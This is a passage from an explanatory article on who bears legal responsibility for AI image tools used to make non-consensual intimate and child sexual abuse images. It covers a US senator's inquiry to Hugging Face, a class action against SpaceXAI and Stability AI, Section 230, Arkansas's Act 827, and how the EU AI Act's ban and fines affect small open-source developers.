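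On the same day, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, the ranking member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Clément Delangue. She asked him to say by 20 August how many Spaces Hugging Face had identified as capable of making NCII, how many it had removed, and how a person could report that someone had used one against them. Hassan wrote that Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools. The company had also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

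Hugging Face's argument is reasonable for the platform as a whole, because each Space is a program that somebody else wrote and may send requests to an outside service that Hugging Face doesn't control. But the company could set a narrower rule, such as showing image-editing Spaces in search results only if they check finished pictures. Hassan asked whether it had ever attempted either measure, and what specific limitations had prevented it. The letter also asked Hugging Face to explain its own role in preventing misuse and those of the Space's operator, the model's developer and any outside service. The law hasn't settled those roles, so each party can plausibly say that another is responsible.

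### A host and a publisher in the same lawsuit

An American class action against SpaceXAI (formerly Musk's xAI) and Stability AI may test how far responsibility extends beyond the person who makes a picture. In July 2026 new plaintiffs joined the case and alleged that people had used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children (Huo, 2026, *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*).

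SpaceXAI is best known for hosting its models and Stability AI for publishing them, so the two companies are likely to need different defences. A host can hardly argue that it had no opportunity to intervene. A publisher can make that argument, but it chose to give up the opportunity, and a plaintiff could argue that the abuse was foreseeable at the time.

Responsibility may be harder to prove against a company that publishes a model's weights than against one that hosts the model. A host's records can show that its service produced a particular picture, and a court can order the company to hand them over. Someone harmed by a picture made with a published model may have only the picture. Even if an expert can trace it to Stable Diffusion, other people may have fine-tuned the model, written the program that ran it and typed the prompt, and the base model's developer could blame each of them.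 If courts accept that argument, publishing weights would reduce a company's legal risk while also reducing its control over the model, which is a poor incentive.

It is also unclear whether Section 230, the American law that generally protects online services from being sued over what their users post, covers a picture that a company's own model generates at a user's request. A model-sharing site that stores adapters uploaded by its users has a stronger claim to this protection than the operator of an image generator.

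Arkansas's Act 827 applies to developers that lack reasonable safeguards. This approach is closer to the EU's second test than to the Take It Down Act, which focuses on sharing and removal. Arkansas will have difficulty enforcing the law against a developer in China or a pseudonymous hobbyist, but most large American companies would find it hard to ignore.

### The burden on small developers

Before the EU adopted its ban, AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies the effects of automated systems, warned against holding open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others. According to Köver, the organisation argued that this would paralyse free research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. A university team with no lawyer, no safety staff and no income from its model could decide that publishing isn't worth the risk, even if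 the model would never have harmed anyone.

The European Union's regulation meets much of this objection. It creates liability only for results that are foreseeable, reproducible and possible without significant modification. The safeguards have to be reasonable for the particular system, and the AI Act already exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. That exemption helps a laboratory that keeps its model to itself more than one that publishes the weights.

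For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is also the lower of the two amounts, not the higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A start-up with €2 million in annual turnover would face at most €140,000, compared with €35 million under the general rule. Even the smaller fine could close the company, and a university or an individual may not qualify for the lower limit.

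Some safeguards cost little. For example, a small team could use LAION's existing scores to filter sexual pictures out of its training data instead of building its own classifier. Others are expensive, and a small team may struggle to show that its safeguards meet the "state of the art", a standard that the richest companies set. Nobody seems to have settled how to show this for an open model, so the cost is hard to predict. The Commission's original proposal didn't contain the ban, so any cost estimate for that proposal wouldn't have included it. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital-rights network EDRi, is sceptical of the new prohibitions, describing them as "purported to address real harms".

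Exempting small developers completely would leave a large gap. Stability AI was a start-up when it published Stable Diffusion, which grew partly out of university research, and a small developer's model can harm victims as much as a large one's. Several of the most popular open video models come from large companies such as Alibaba and Nvidia, which can afford to filter and test. It would make more sense for the duty to depend on what a model can do and how many people are likely to use it. A laboratory publishing an experimental model that draws blurry faces would then have to do very little, while anyone publishing a realistic image editor would have to test whether it undresses people on request, which takes an afternoon and a few AI-generated photographs.
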